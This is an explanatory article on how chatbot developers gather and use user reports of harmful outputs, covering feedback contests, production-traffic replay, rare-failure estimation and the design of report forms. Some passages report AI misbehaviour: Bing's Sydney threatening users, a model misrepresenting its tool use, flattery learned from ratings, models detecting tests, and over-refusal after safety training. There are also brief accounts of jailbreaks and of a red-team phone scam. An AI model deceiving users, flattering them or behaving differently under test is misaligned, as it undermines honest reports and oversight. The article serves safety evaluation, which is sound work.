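# Collecting user feedback on harmful outputs of deployed language models

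## What developers ask users to report, and why

Chatbot developers ask users to report harmful outputs, meaning answers that could hurt the user or someone else, or that break the developer's safety rules. Developers search these reports for failures their own tests missed and use what they find to correct the language model. OpenAI made a detailed request of this kind on 30 November 2022, the day it opened ChatGPT to the public.

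OpenAI (2022) said it released ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect user feedback. It acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, followed harmful instructions or showed bias. Users could report problematic outputs through the chat interface. They could also report errors by the content filter, a separate program that warns about unsafe text or blocks it. OpenAI wanted reports of both false negatives, where the filter lets harmful text through, and false positives, where it stops harmless text. It was "particularly interested" in harmful outputs that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions".

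An adversarial user is trying to make the model fail. Developers pay people to do this before a release, which is called red teaming, and others do it for fun. Non-adversarial conditions are those of ordinary use, such as when a parent asks about a child's fever or a student asks which cleaning products are safe to mix. Neither wants a dangerous answer. OpenAI did not explain why it cared most about these cases, but it said it hoped to learn of issues it was "not already aware of". Members of the public bring particular worries and odd phrasings that a company can't easily reproduce by hiring experts to attack its model.

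To encourage reports, OpenAI ran a competition. The official rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered up to twenty prizes of $500 in credits for its API, the paid interface through which programmers build on its models. So the whole prize fund came to at most $10,000, in a currency of little use to anyone who doesn't write software. Entries closed on 31 December. Three OpenAI employees were to score each one on three equally weighted criteria:

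- how far it helped the company understand harm in non-adversarial conditions;
- whether it raised something new or improved the company's understanding of the system;
- whether it suggested ways to gather feedback from a wider set of people.

Ties went to the entry with the higher score for non-adversarial harm.

OpenAI credited the idea partly to bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who report security holes. In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harm from automated systems, had published a report by Josh Kenway and colleagues on whether such payments could also uncover algorithmic harm. Twitter had already tried a bounty for bias in 2021. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (Smith, 2022) summarizes the report's recommendations, one of which was to guarantee some form of public disclosure. OpenAI offered a prize but did not guarantee disclosure.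 The contest rules allowed OpenAI to decide whether to publish the winning entries and gave it a perpetual licence to use every submission. Outsiders could ask for the winners' names but had no right to read their findings.

OpenAI also said in the launch post that it planned "regular model updates" to work on the known faults. Less than three months later, it acknowledged in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that users had been sharing outputs they found politically biased or offensive, and that many of their concerns were valid.

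### Iterative deployment and its critics

The request follows from a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, learns from how people use it, corrects it, and releases it again. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published by March 2025, contains its fullest defence of the policy. OpenAI had once expected very powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, and under that assumption it makes sense to treat each model with outsized caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If progress is gradual, experience with the current system is the best guide to making the next one safe, and society gets time to adapt.

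There is some evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. In 2020 OpenAI began to let outside developers build on GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. Its staff had worried most about political disinformation, and had capped the length of generated text to hinder it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the caps had little effect on violations, and that real abuse included things that had not featured much in the company's planning, such as spam for dubious medical products. These were cases of deliberate misuse, so they don't directly show that ordinary use is as surprising. But they show that a well-informed developer guessed wrong about what people would do with its model, and there is no obvious reason why its guesses about well-meaning users would be better.

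The objection is that somebody has to suffer the failure before anyone can report it. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) collected reactions to the 2025 statement. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and thought no other industry would get away with it. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it an excuse for releasing products without first testing them properly in isolation.

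Two of the other critics had narrower complaints. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research and first author on the 2022 account of lessons from deployment, does not object to releasing models in steps. He objected to the burden of proof. He read the statement as treating concerns as alarmist, and telling developers to "just keep shipping", unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative questioned the premise. He told Nolan that iteration works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be so alike. This seems to be the central issue, because if a new model differs sharply from the old one, reports about the old one are a poor guide to what the new one will get wrong. OpenAI partly concedes the point, describing insights from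 earlier models as "useful but not definitive".

OpenAI replies that releasing a model need not mean releasing it to everybody. It expects to limit some models to trusted users or controlled settings, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts a stage of closely monitored internal use before any external release. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long-running tasks that had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

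That last episode supports both sides. Real use revealed what tests had missed, but a small group of monitored employees was enough to reveal it. Employees of an AI company are not typical users, though, and are unlikely to include a frightened fourteen-year-old or someone who trusts a chatbot over a doctor. Staged release reduces the harm to the public from ordinary use, but some will remain. The case for asking users to report it is strong even if one thinks the release was a mistake, because the failures will happen either way and the developer learns less from them without reports.

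### How a chat model is built and changed

A report's effect depends on what the developer can change. OpenAI built the first ChatGPT roughly as follows, and this outline is a reasonable guide to later chat models, though the details have changed.

1. The developer trains a neural network on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The result can continue almost any text fluently, but nothing yet makes it behave like an assistant.
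2. People write example conversations. For ChatGPT, human trainers played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
3. Trainers rank several alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. The developer uses the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives a score to any answer.
4. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI repeated the ranking and the adjustment several times.

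Training after the text prediction stage is called post-training, and the score used in it is called a reward signal. Through this signal, the model learns the preferences of whoever supplied the rankings, including preferences nobody meant to teach. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. Corrections also have side effects. When OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious, it declined questions it could have answered correctly.

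Two further parts, the system prompt and the content filter, sit outside the trained network. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, for example to recommend emergency services when a user describes certain symptoms. The content filter checks text separately. A developer can change either one quickly because neither change requires retraining the model. Both are also fairly imprecise, since an instruction in the system prompt applies to every conversation, relevant or not, and a filter that blocks all talk of overdoses will also block a worried parent's questions about them.

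Developers make deeper changes by training a new version. They add example answers or new rankings to the next round of post-training, then compare the candidate with the current model on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test conversations. The trained network doesn't change between versions, so a user who tells the chatbot it is wrong may well get a better answer in that conversation, but the correction doesn't change the model for other users.

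In an invented case, a man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot which cold remedy to buy, and it recommends a decongestant without mentioning that decongestants can raise blood pressure. His pharmacist catches the mistake. The man clicks the report button under the answer, chooses "harmful" and writes one sentence about what the pharmacist said. A reviewer at the company reads the report and asks the model the same question in twenty different wordings, and eight of the answers lack the warning. That week an engineer adds a line to the system prompt about checking for existing conditions before recommending medicines. Meanwhile, a contract pharmacist writes good answers to a range of similar questions for the next round of post-training, and the team adds a separate batch of such questions to the evaluation set. Some weeks later, the candidate version gives the warning in nearly every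 test conversation and still answers harmless questions about cold remedies. The company replaces the old model with it but never tells the man what happened after his report.

### Reports and the other sources of information

A user report, like his, is a deliberate message to the developer that a particular output was wrong or harmful. It can include facts from outside the conversation, such as what the pharmacist said, but only if someone notices the problem, finds the form and takes the trouble to fill it in. Developers therefore also use three other sources, which are easy to confuse with user reports because companies tend to call all of them "feedback".

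A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an output, with or without a reason. It takes one click but conveys little, since a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was dangerous or dull, or that the user disliked a refusal. Ratings can still strongly affect a model's behavior. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how feedback through ChatGPT's interface helps to align later outputs with users' preferences. Using ratings this way can also make a model worse. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, cite the 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which OpenAI traced in part to a reward signal that drew on thumbs ratings.

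In-conversation feedback is the correction, complaint or praise that a user types to the chatbot itself. Researchers sort negative feedback into four types: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found that feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns. Much of this feedback, such as a request to label the axis of a graph, has nothing to do with harm. Praise is rarer and can be misleading, since some users praised the model for going along with improper requests.

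Although this feedback is noisy, it can hold information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition that keeps a database command from erasing every record. They then asked other models to improve the damaged answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. A small model repaired 42.7% of the answers without the comment and 77.9% with it, while a large model repaired 86.3% and 95.6%. With comments from real conversations, the repair rate rose from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the large one. The figures for real conversations are uncertain because an automated judge decided what counted as a repair, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to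 discard about half of the real comments because they reflected personal taste. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe, then complained that it wasn't vegan, which they hadn't mentioned before.

Developers need only users' permission to analyse production traffic, the real conversations that people have with a deployed model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details automatically removed beforehand. The main technique is to take a past conversation, delete the old model's answer, have a candidate model write a new one, and check the result for unwanted behaviour. This can expose behaviour that no user would think to report. In one case, the model used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

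It also moves some of the discovery to before release, which partly answers the complaint about experimenting on the public, although the conversations themselves come from earlier public releases. But OpenAI analysed only the ChatGPT conversations of users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and by default it doesn't use business customers' data for that purpose, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The simulation also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure at that threshold would still occur about 500 times a day, and each time the user could report it.

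## Failures in ordinary use compared with failures found by attack

A developer can look for harmful outputs by attacking the model or by observing ordinary use. Attackers try one wording after another and build on whatever works, so they end up with something close to the worst output they can get. Ordinary users aren't searching for failures, so the failures they encounter roughly reflect how often people ask each kind of question. Observing ordinary use therefore shows which failures occur without an attack, and how often.

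Microsoft's red team tests the company's products both as ordinary users and as attackers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) consider it "probably worse" when an ordinary user triggers a harmful output by accident than when an attacker gets the same output with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training). They note that most safety research still assumes hostile intent. They don't explain why the accident is worse, but a plausible reason is that the attacker wanted the output and knew what it was.

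A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers also can't tell from a single successful attack how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another harmful answer. To measure the frequency, they have to repeat prompts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues checked an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. This was a small measurement of ordinary use, although the testers chose the prompts.

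### Expected harm

Frequency matters because harm adds up over all the conversations a model has. For a given day:

**expected harm = Σ (frequency × failure probability × severity)**

The sum runs over situations, such as "a parent asks about a medicine dose". Frequency is the number of such conversations per day. Failure probability is the chance that the model gives a harmful output in one of them, and severity is the average harm from one such output. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the same three factors to estimate real risk from a model's failure rate on a test.

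The figures below are invented, and severity is in arbitrary points.

| Situation | Conversations a day | Failure probability | Severity | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks about the dose of a child's medicine | 20,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 100 |
| A fraudster uses a known jailbreak to get a scam email | 25 | 40% | 5 | 50 |
| Someone seeks help with a weapon that could kill thousands | 1 | 0.01% | 2,000,000 | 200 |

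The jailbreak succeeds 400 times as often per attempt as the dosing question gets a wrong answer, so it would rank far higher in a table of failure rates. But it does half as much harm, because so few people try it. A developer who fixed only the failures found by attack would leave the more harmful dosing failure in place.

The weapon row complicates this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* warns that a rare catastrophe can matter more than a frequent minor harm, and here the weapon row outweighs both of the others. But at one attempt a day and one success in 10,000, the first success would come after about 27 years on average. User reports can't measure a probability that low, and waiting for them would mean letting the harm happen first. The ranking is also sensitive to this probability. If it were actually one in 40,000, the weapon row would fall to 50 points, below the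 parents' question.

Severity depends on the user as well as the output. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a seven-point scale for grading advice by how likely it is to harm the particular user. Its examples at the top of the scale include advising someone with no income to take on major debt. The same advice might be harmless to a user with a good salary, and a tester who sees only the text can't tell which user is reading it.

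### The case for each method

Attack testing can happen before release, and it covers harms that users will never report. Someone who gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot has no reason to complain, and the victims of misuse may not be users at all, in which case they have no report button to click. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues got a model to accept the goal of running a scam, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could run the scam by phone automatically.

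Attacks also deserve attention when they are rare, because they can become common overnight. Handmade jailbreaks circulate on internet forums, so their use can grow far faster than the number of parents asking about medicine. If the jailbreak in the table spread and attempts rose from 25 a day to 25,000, the expected harm would rise from 50 points to 50,000.

Testers can only test situations they think of, so feedback from ordinary use can reveal failures they miss. Long conversations take a lot of effort to stage. Vulnerable users are hard to imitate, though Microsoft's red team has tried, playing people who had lost a loved one or who spoke of harming themselves. On BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, over a third of the inappropriate messages arose in ordinary conversations. OpenAI has admitted that the tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious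 users. Reports from ordinary use also show the actual consequences of a failure, whereas a red team has to guess how severe they would be.

The two cases are compatible because they concern different rows of the table. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests running red teaming alongside field testing to learn whether the weaknesses that attackers find also appear in regular use. Two early releases show how much a company can miss if it tests only before deployment.

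### Bing chat, February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Within days, some users were having very strange conversations with it. Allyn reported in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* that the chatbot told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that he was ugly and that people compared him to Hitler. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he didn't really love his spouse.

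*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the chatbot's first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into an unintended tone. Microsoft explained that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. The same post reported that 71% of testers had given the answers a thumbs-up. The two findings are compatible, because an average over mostly short, routine searches is a poor measure of how the chatbot behaves in a rare two-hour chat.

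Microsoft's testing during development had not included hours-long conversations with the chatbot about personal matters. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that "we didn't quite predict that people would use the technology in this way".

Microsoft responded on 17 February, about ten days after the launch, by capping chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In terms of the formula, the cap cut the frequency of long sessions to zero without changing how the model behaved in them. Users who liked long chats objected, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, adding that internal testing would not typically find such "long and intricate" sessions. By mid-March the limits were moving to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat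 now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023).

How far this counts as ordinary use is debatable. O'Brien and Roose were reporters trying out a new product, and O'Brien's trouble began when he asked whether Microsoft should shut it down. But they didn't use jailbreaks, and many curious people ask a new chatbot about itself.

The larger complication is that a user seems to have reported the behaviour months earlier, although Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, in which Deepa Gupta quoted rude and threatening replies from a chatbot called Sydney. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot allegedly answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Microsoft later confirmed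 that Sydney, which it had been testing in India, was a forerunner of the new Bing.

Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resemble what others met in February. Ben Schmidt, an executive at a data-mapping firm who drew attention to the post, said the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. If the post is authentic, ordinary use had revealed the failure early enough to act on, but the report went to someone who could do nothing with it. Scott may have been right about the lab, but Microsoft had already taken the chatbot outside the lab, in India. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Allyn that Microsoft had not released the new Bing responsibly, and the forum post strengthens that criticism.

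### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, short summaries written by a language model and placed with search results. People soon shared absurd ones. One gave a serious answer to a question about how many rocks to eat, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

According to Google's *AI Overviews*, the company had red-teamed the feature, evaluated samples of typical queries and tested it on a proportion of search traffic. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries wouldn't have contained the question. Few web pages discussed it seriously either. A geological software company's website was one of the few to address it at all, in a republished satirical article that the Overview accurately summarized. The pizza advice was a related error,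 in which the system treated jokes from discussion forums as serious advice.

By the time Google published this account, about two weeks after the launch, it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved the detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and potentially misleading forum posts, and tightened the rules for when health questions produce an Overview. Google looked for patterns in the examples and made changes that would also cover queries nobody had sent yet. This is a better response than blocking the question about rocks.

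Some of what circulated did not come from ordinary use. Google said that some new searches seemed aimed at producing errors, and that many screenshots were fake, including some on dangerous subjects such as smoking while pregnant. After a public launch, reports from amateur attackers arrive mixed with those from ordinary users.

Google also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview, which allows up to about 143 violations per billion such queries. Each unique query counts once, whether one person or a million people ask it, so the figure isn't a frequency in the sense of the formula. Google didn't say whether the glue advice counted as a violation, and an Overview can be wrong without breaking a content policy.

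### Replaying past conversations

Google's samples failed partly because the product changed what people asked. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has it answer past conversations, a method called production-traffic replay. The same problem limits replay, but it is still much better than hand-picked tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from writing forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about its tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

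For comparison, they used a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Across several releases, they looked at misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and that both methods had forecast. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in seven, which is about chance level. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's performance on difficult prompts is a poor guide to what its users will encounter.

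Forecasting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI reports that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the browsing tool as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can probably reduce. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, replay was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It did better when rates changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

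Another advantage of replay over artificial tests is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 99% of those from each group of conventional tests.

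For reasonably common failures, replay can replace much of the work of writing test questions by hand and guessing how typical they are, but attack testing is still needed to find rare ones. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has just under a 10% chance of containing even one case (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most valuable data for safety evaluation.

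Replay can't replace user reports either, because the automated grader has no access to facts from outside the conversation. The ChatGPT data also left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and people probably use temporary chats for some of their most sensitive questions. The new model writes only the next response, so replay doesn't show how a long conversation would have developed with that model from the start. Early experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but a Bing-style failure that builds up over two hours is still a concern.

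Outsiders can make rougher estimates of misbehaviour rates from public chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Their estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. They were much less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which people rarely gave to chatbots in 2023.

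### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Replay normally collects one new answer in each of many situations. Another approach is to ask the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. They first collected the single answer each model gives to a request when it always picks the most likely next word. They then collected 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness in word choice.

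| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model that refuses once may therefore comply on the five-thousandth attempt, and a popular service soon reaches its five-thousandth attempt. But generating 10,000 answers to every question is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events:

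1. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more readily. This produces an unsafe version of the same model.
2. They collect answers from the unsafe version, and an automated judge marks the harmful ones.
3. They calculate how probable each harmful answer is under the real model compared with the unsafe version, and use that ratio as the answer's weight.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, harmless ones included.

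The estimate is (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x), where k is the number of answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(x) and q(x) are the answer's probabilities under the real and unsafe models. If 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less probable under the real model, the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the real model directly would take about 10,000 answers on average to produce one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report needing 30 times fewer samples on another small model with a related technique, which blends the model with a variant that has had less safety training.

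Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, which may be the most useful result for anyone reading user reports. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from roughly one in a million to almost one in five with the worst rephrasing. A developer who tests a single phrasing can therefore misjudge the failure probability by a factor of about 200,000. Estimates over many phrasings are more reliable, and Angell and colleagues used them to predict the worst cases among requests they had held back.

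These methods can replace brute-force sampling, and they give attack testers the probability of a failure, which a single successful attack doesn't provide. Testers still have to decide which questions to ask. Most requests in the main experiment openly sought harm, and the tests on innocent requests used 20 leading questions each for flattery and invented facts. The method of Angell and colleagues also needs access to the model's internal workings, depends on a fallible judge, and has so far covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of everyday prompts and estimating failure rates across it. That would supply the missing frequencies, but building it would first require knowing what people ask and how they word it.

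## Building the channels through which users report

A report sent from inside a chat can show a developer the exact wording of a user's request. Small choices in the design of buttons and forms affect whether people send such reports and whether reviewers can act on them.

Few researchers have studied those decisions. Frik and colleagues, two of whom work for the online marketplace eBay, did so in three stages. They first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, as of early 2025. Eight, including the assistants on Yelp and Tripadvisor, had no dedicated way to give feedback. The other 32, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, did. Next, 24 eBay employees, among them designers, engineers and lawyers, each graded three products on 11 criteria, such as how easily a user could find where to start giving feedback. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a clickable mock-up of a new feedback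 form in one-hour video interviews. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined that it had gone wrong in a particular way, such as by producing something offensive, and tried to report the problem while thinking aloud.

The study is more useful for identifying confusing designs than for measuring how many people they confuse. The 13 participants, all US residents aged 36 to 70, reported imaginary problems with a shopping site. The graders all worked for eBay, which also funded the research. Frik and colleagues didn't measure whether a better form brings in more reports or more useful ones.

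### Where the button sits

Every participant noticed thumbs icons directly below the AI's output. Icons on top of a picture were easier to miss. Some products hide the icons until the user hovers over the answer or holds a finger on it, which makes them harder to find. Some let users send feedback from the website but not from a phone. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, 27 of the 78 people who had never used the feedback features said this was because they didn't know the option existed.

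Users also guess what the feedback is about from the position of the icons, and participants in the eBay study disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the item just generated or to the whole feature. Thumbs under each chatbot answer are less ambiguous. But when harm builds up over a long conversation, as in the early Bing chats, there is no single answer to rate, and Frik and colleagues found that few products accepted feedback on a whole chat.

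### Thumbs or a separate route

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are familiar to users and take one click. The alternatives did worse in the interviews. Participants found a five-star scale too fine-grained, and a plain text link could be harder to notice. Some participants were unsure how a flag icon beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down.

The thumbs icons worked less well for serious problems. When the imagined output was potentially harmful, some participants passed over the icons at first, especially if they took them to be only a vote. They searched the three-dot menu for a way to report, or looked for customer support. Some expected to complain to the chatbot directly. For these users, a developer could have the chatbot offer to open the report form whenever someone tells it that an answer was dangerous.

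A separate route for reporting harm looks suited to serious problems, and the developer can send its reports to a faster queue. But users then have to choose between two routes, often with little guidance. Frik and colleagues found some menus that listed "Send Feedback" next to "Report Violation", and others that just said "Report". Routes for legal complaints tended to be long and full of text. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs buttons as the main way to give feedback and adding "Report a problem", with a flag icon, in a menu. The thumbs-down form should still list harm as a reason, so that users can report it there too.

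OpenAI and Google have built somewhat different reporting channels. In ChatGPT, OpenAI directs users to click thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a separate web form, *Report Content*, with fields for the content's web address and whether the reporter believes it is illegal. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a Gemini user can click "Bad response" and choose "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason. "Report a problem" is in the help menu, and "Report legal issue" is in a menu under each answer.

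Google requires people to sign in before they report. This discourages spam, but it shuts out anyone harmed by an answer that somebody else received. OpenAI accepts reports about shared conversations from people who aren't signed in (OpenAI, *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*). Google also prevents people with school accounts from adding comments or files to a rating, so a pupil who gets a frightening answer can mark it as bad but can't use the rating form to explain what happened.

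### Preset reasons and free text

Most products follow a thumbs-down with a list of reasons, a comment box or both. A list is quick to use and lets the developer sort reports automatically, but it also shows users what the developer wants to hear about. Frik and colleagues found that every list they examined covered output quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those put these reasons on a second screen. Someone who sees only "inaccurate", "irrelevant" and "too long" could reasonably conclude that the developer doesn't want reports of harm.

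Unclear wording causes further losses. Some products used phrases such as "overactive refusal" or "being lazy", which make sense mainly to people who build models. In the interviews, participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment. They also had trouble telling when "Stereotyping or bias" applied. Frik and colleagues recommend the following wording.

| Part of the form | Recommended wording | Reason |
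|---|---|---|
| Label above the thumbs | "Share feedback" | Participants noticed labelled icons more easily |
| Text that appears over the thumbs-down icon | "Give negative feedback" | "Not helpful" could steer users away from reporting harm |
| Heading of the details form | "Would you like to tell us more?" | Users can see that the details are optional |
| Reasons for harm and bias | "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful" | Participants tended to choose the narrower original reasons together |
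| Legal reason | "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue" | Participants doubted that they could judge what was illegal |
| Comment box | "Do you have any additional comments? (Optional)" | With "any other feedback", some thought the box was only for problems missing from the list |

They suggest giving users six to eight reasons to choose from, ending with "Other", and telling them to choose all that apply, because most participants didn't realise they could pick more than one. They would let developers reword or remove reasons that users rarely choose, except those about harm and bias, which matter even when they are rare.

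The two merged reasons suit a shop better than a chatbot. "Inappropriate or harmful" puts a crude joke in the same category as instructions for an overdose. A more basic problem is that many of the worst chatbot answers are harmful because they are wrong. A parent who gets the wrong dose for a child's medicine may well tick "inaccurate", which puts the report among thousands of complaints about minor errors such as wrong film dates. A form for harmful outputs should therefore have one question about what was wrong and another about whether it could hurt someone.

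Only a comment box lets users report facts that aren't in the conversation. Comments take more effort to write than ratings and more time for the developer to read. Of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents, 76% had rated an answer, but only 29% had written a comment. Participants in the eBay study thought a small box invited a short reply, so the box should have room for several sentences. Requiring a comment would probably backfire, because people who don't want to write one may leave without sending even the rating.

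### What the developer receives with a report

A reviewer who sees only the bad answer often can't tell why the model gave it. The cause may be 30 messages earlier, or in a document the user uploaded. Asking users for evidence doesn't work very well. Most of the eBay participants thought a screenshot could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't bother to attach one, and some assumed the company already had a record of the session. Companies therefore attach the conversation automatically, which creates a privacy problem.

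ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*).

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has similar terms. When a user submits a rating, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to erase an ordinary deleted chat from its storage systems within 30 days. The company may use the feedback for training, and its terms make no exception for users who have declined training. It removes the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't collect raw files from connected services such as Google Drive.

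Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a setting called Keep Activity. When users switch it off, Google keeps their chats for only 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But if they then send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and personal content from connected apps. Human reviewers read this material, and Google can use it to develop its machine-learning technologies and keep it for up to three years instead of 72 hours.

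| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can use after a rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation and the user's style settings, without raw files from connected services | The conversation, uploads and content from connected apps; with Keep Activity off, the last 24 hours of chats |
| How long it keeps this | No period given in its terms on training | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
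| Possible use for training after an opt-out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Business customers have more protection, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on their data by default. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* does allow training on chats that an employee rates, but the owner of a company account can turn ratings off. Turning them off protects clients' secrets but also removes the simplest way for staff to report a harmful answer.

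Under the French developer Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, even people who report illegal content give the company a worldwide right to use the reported conversation to improve its services, for as long as the intellectual property rights last.

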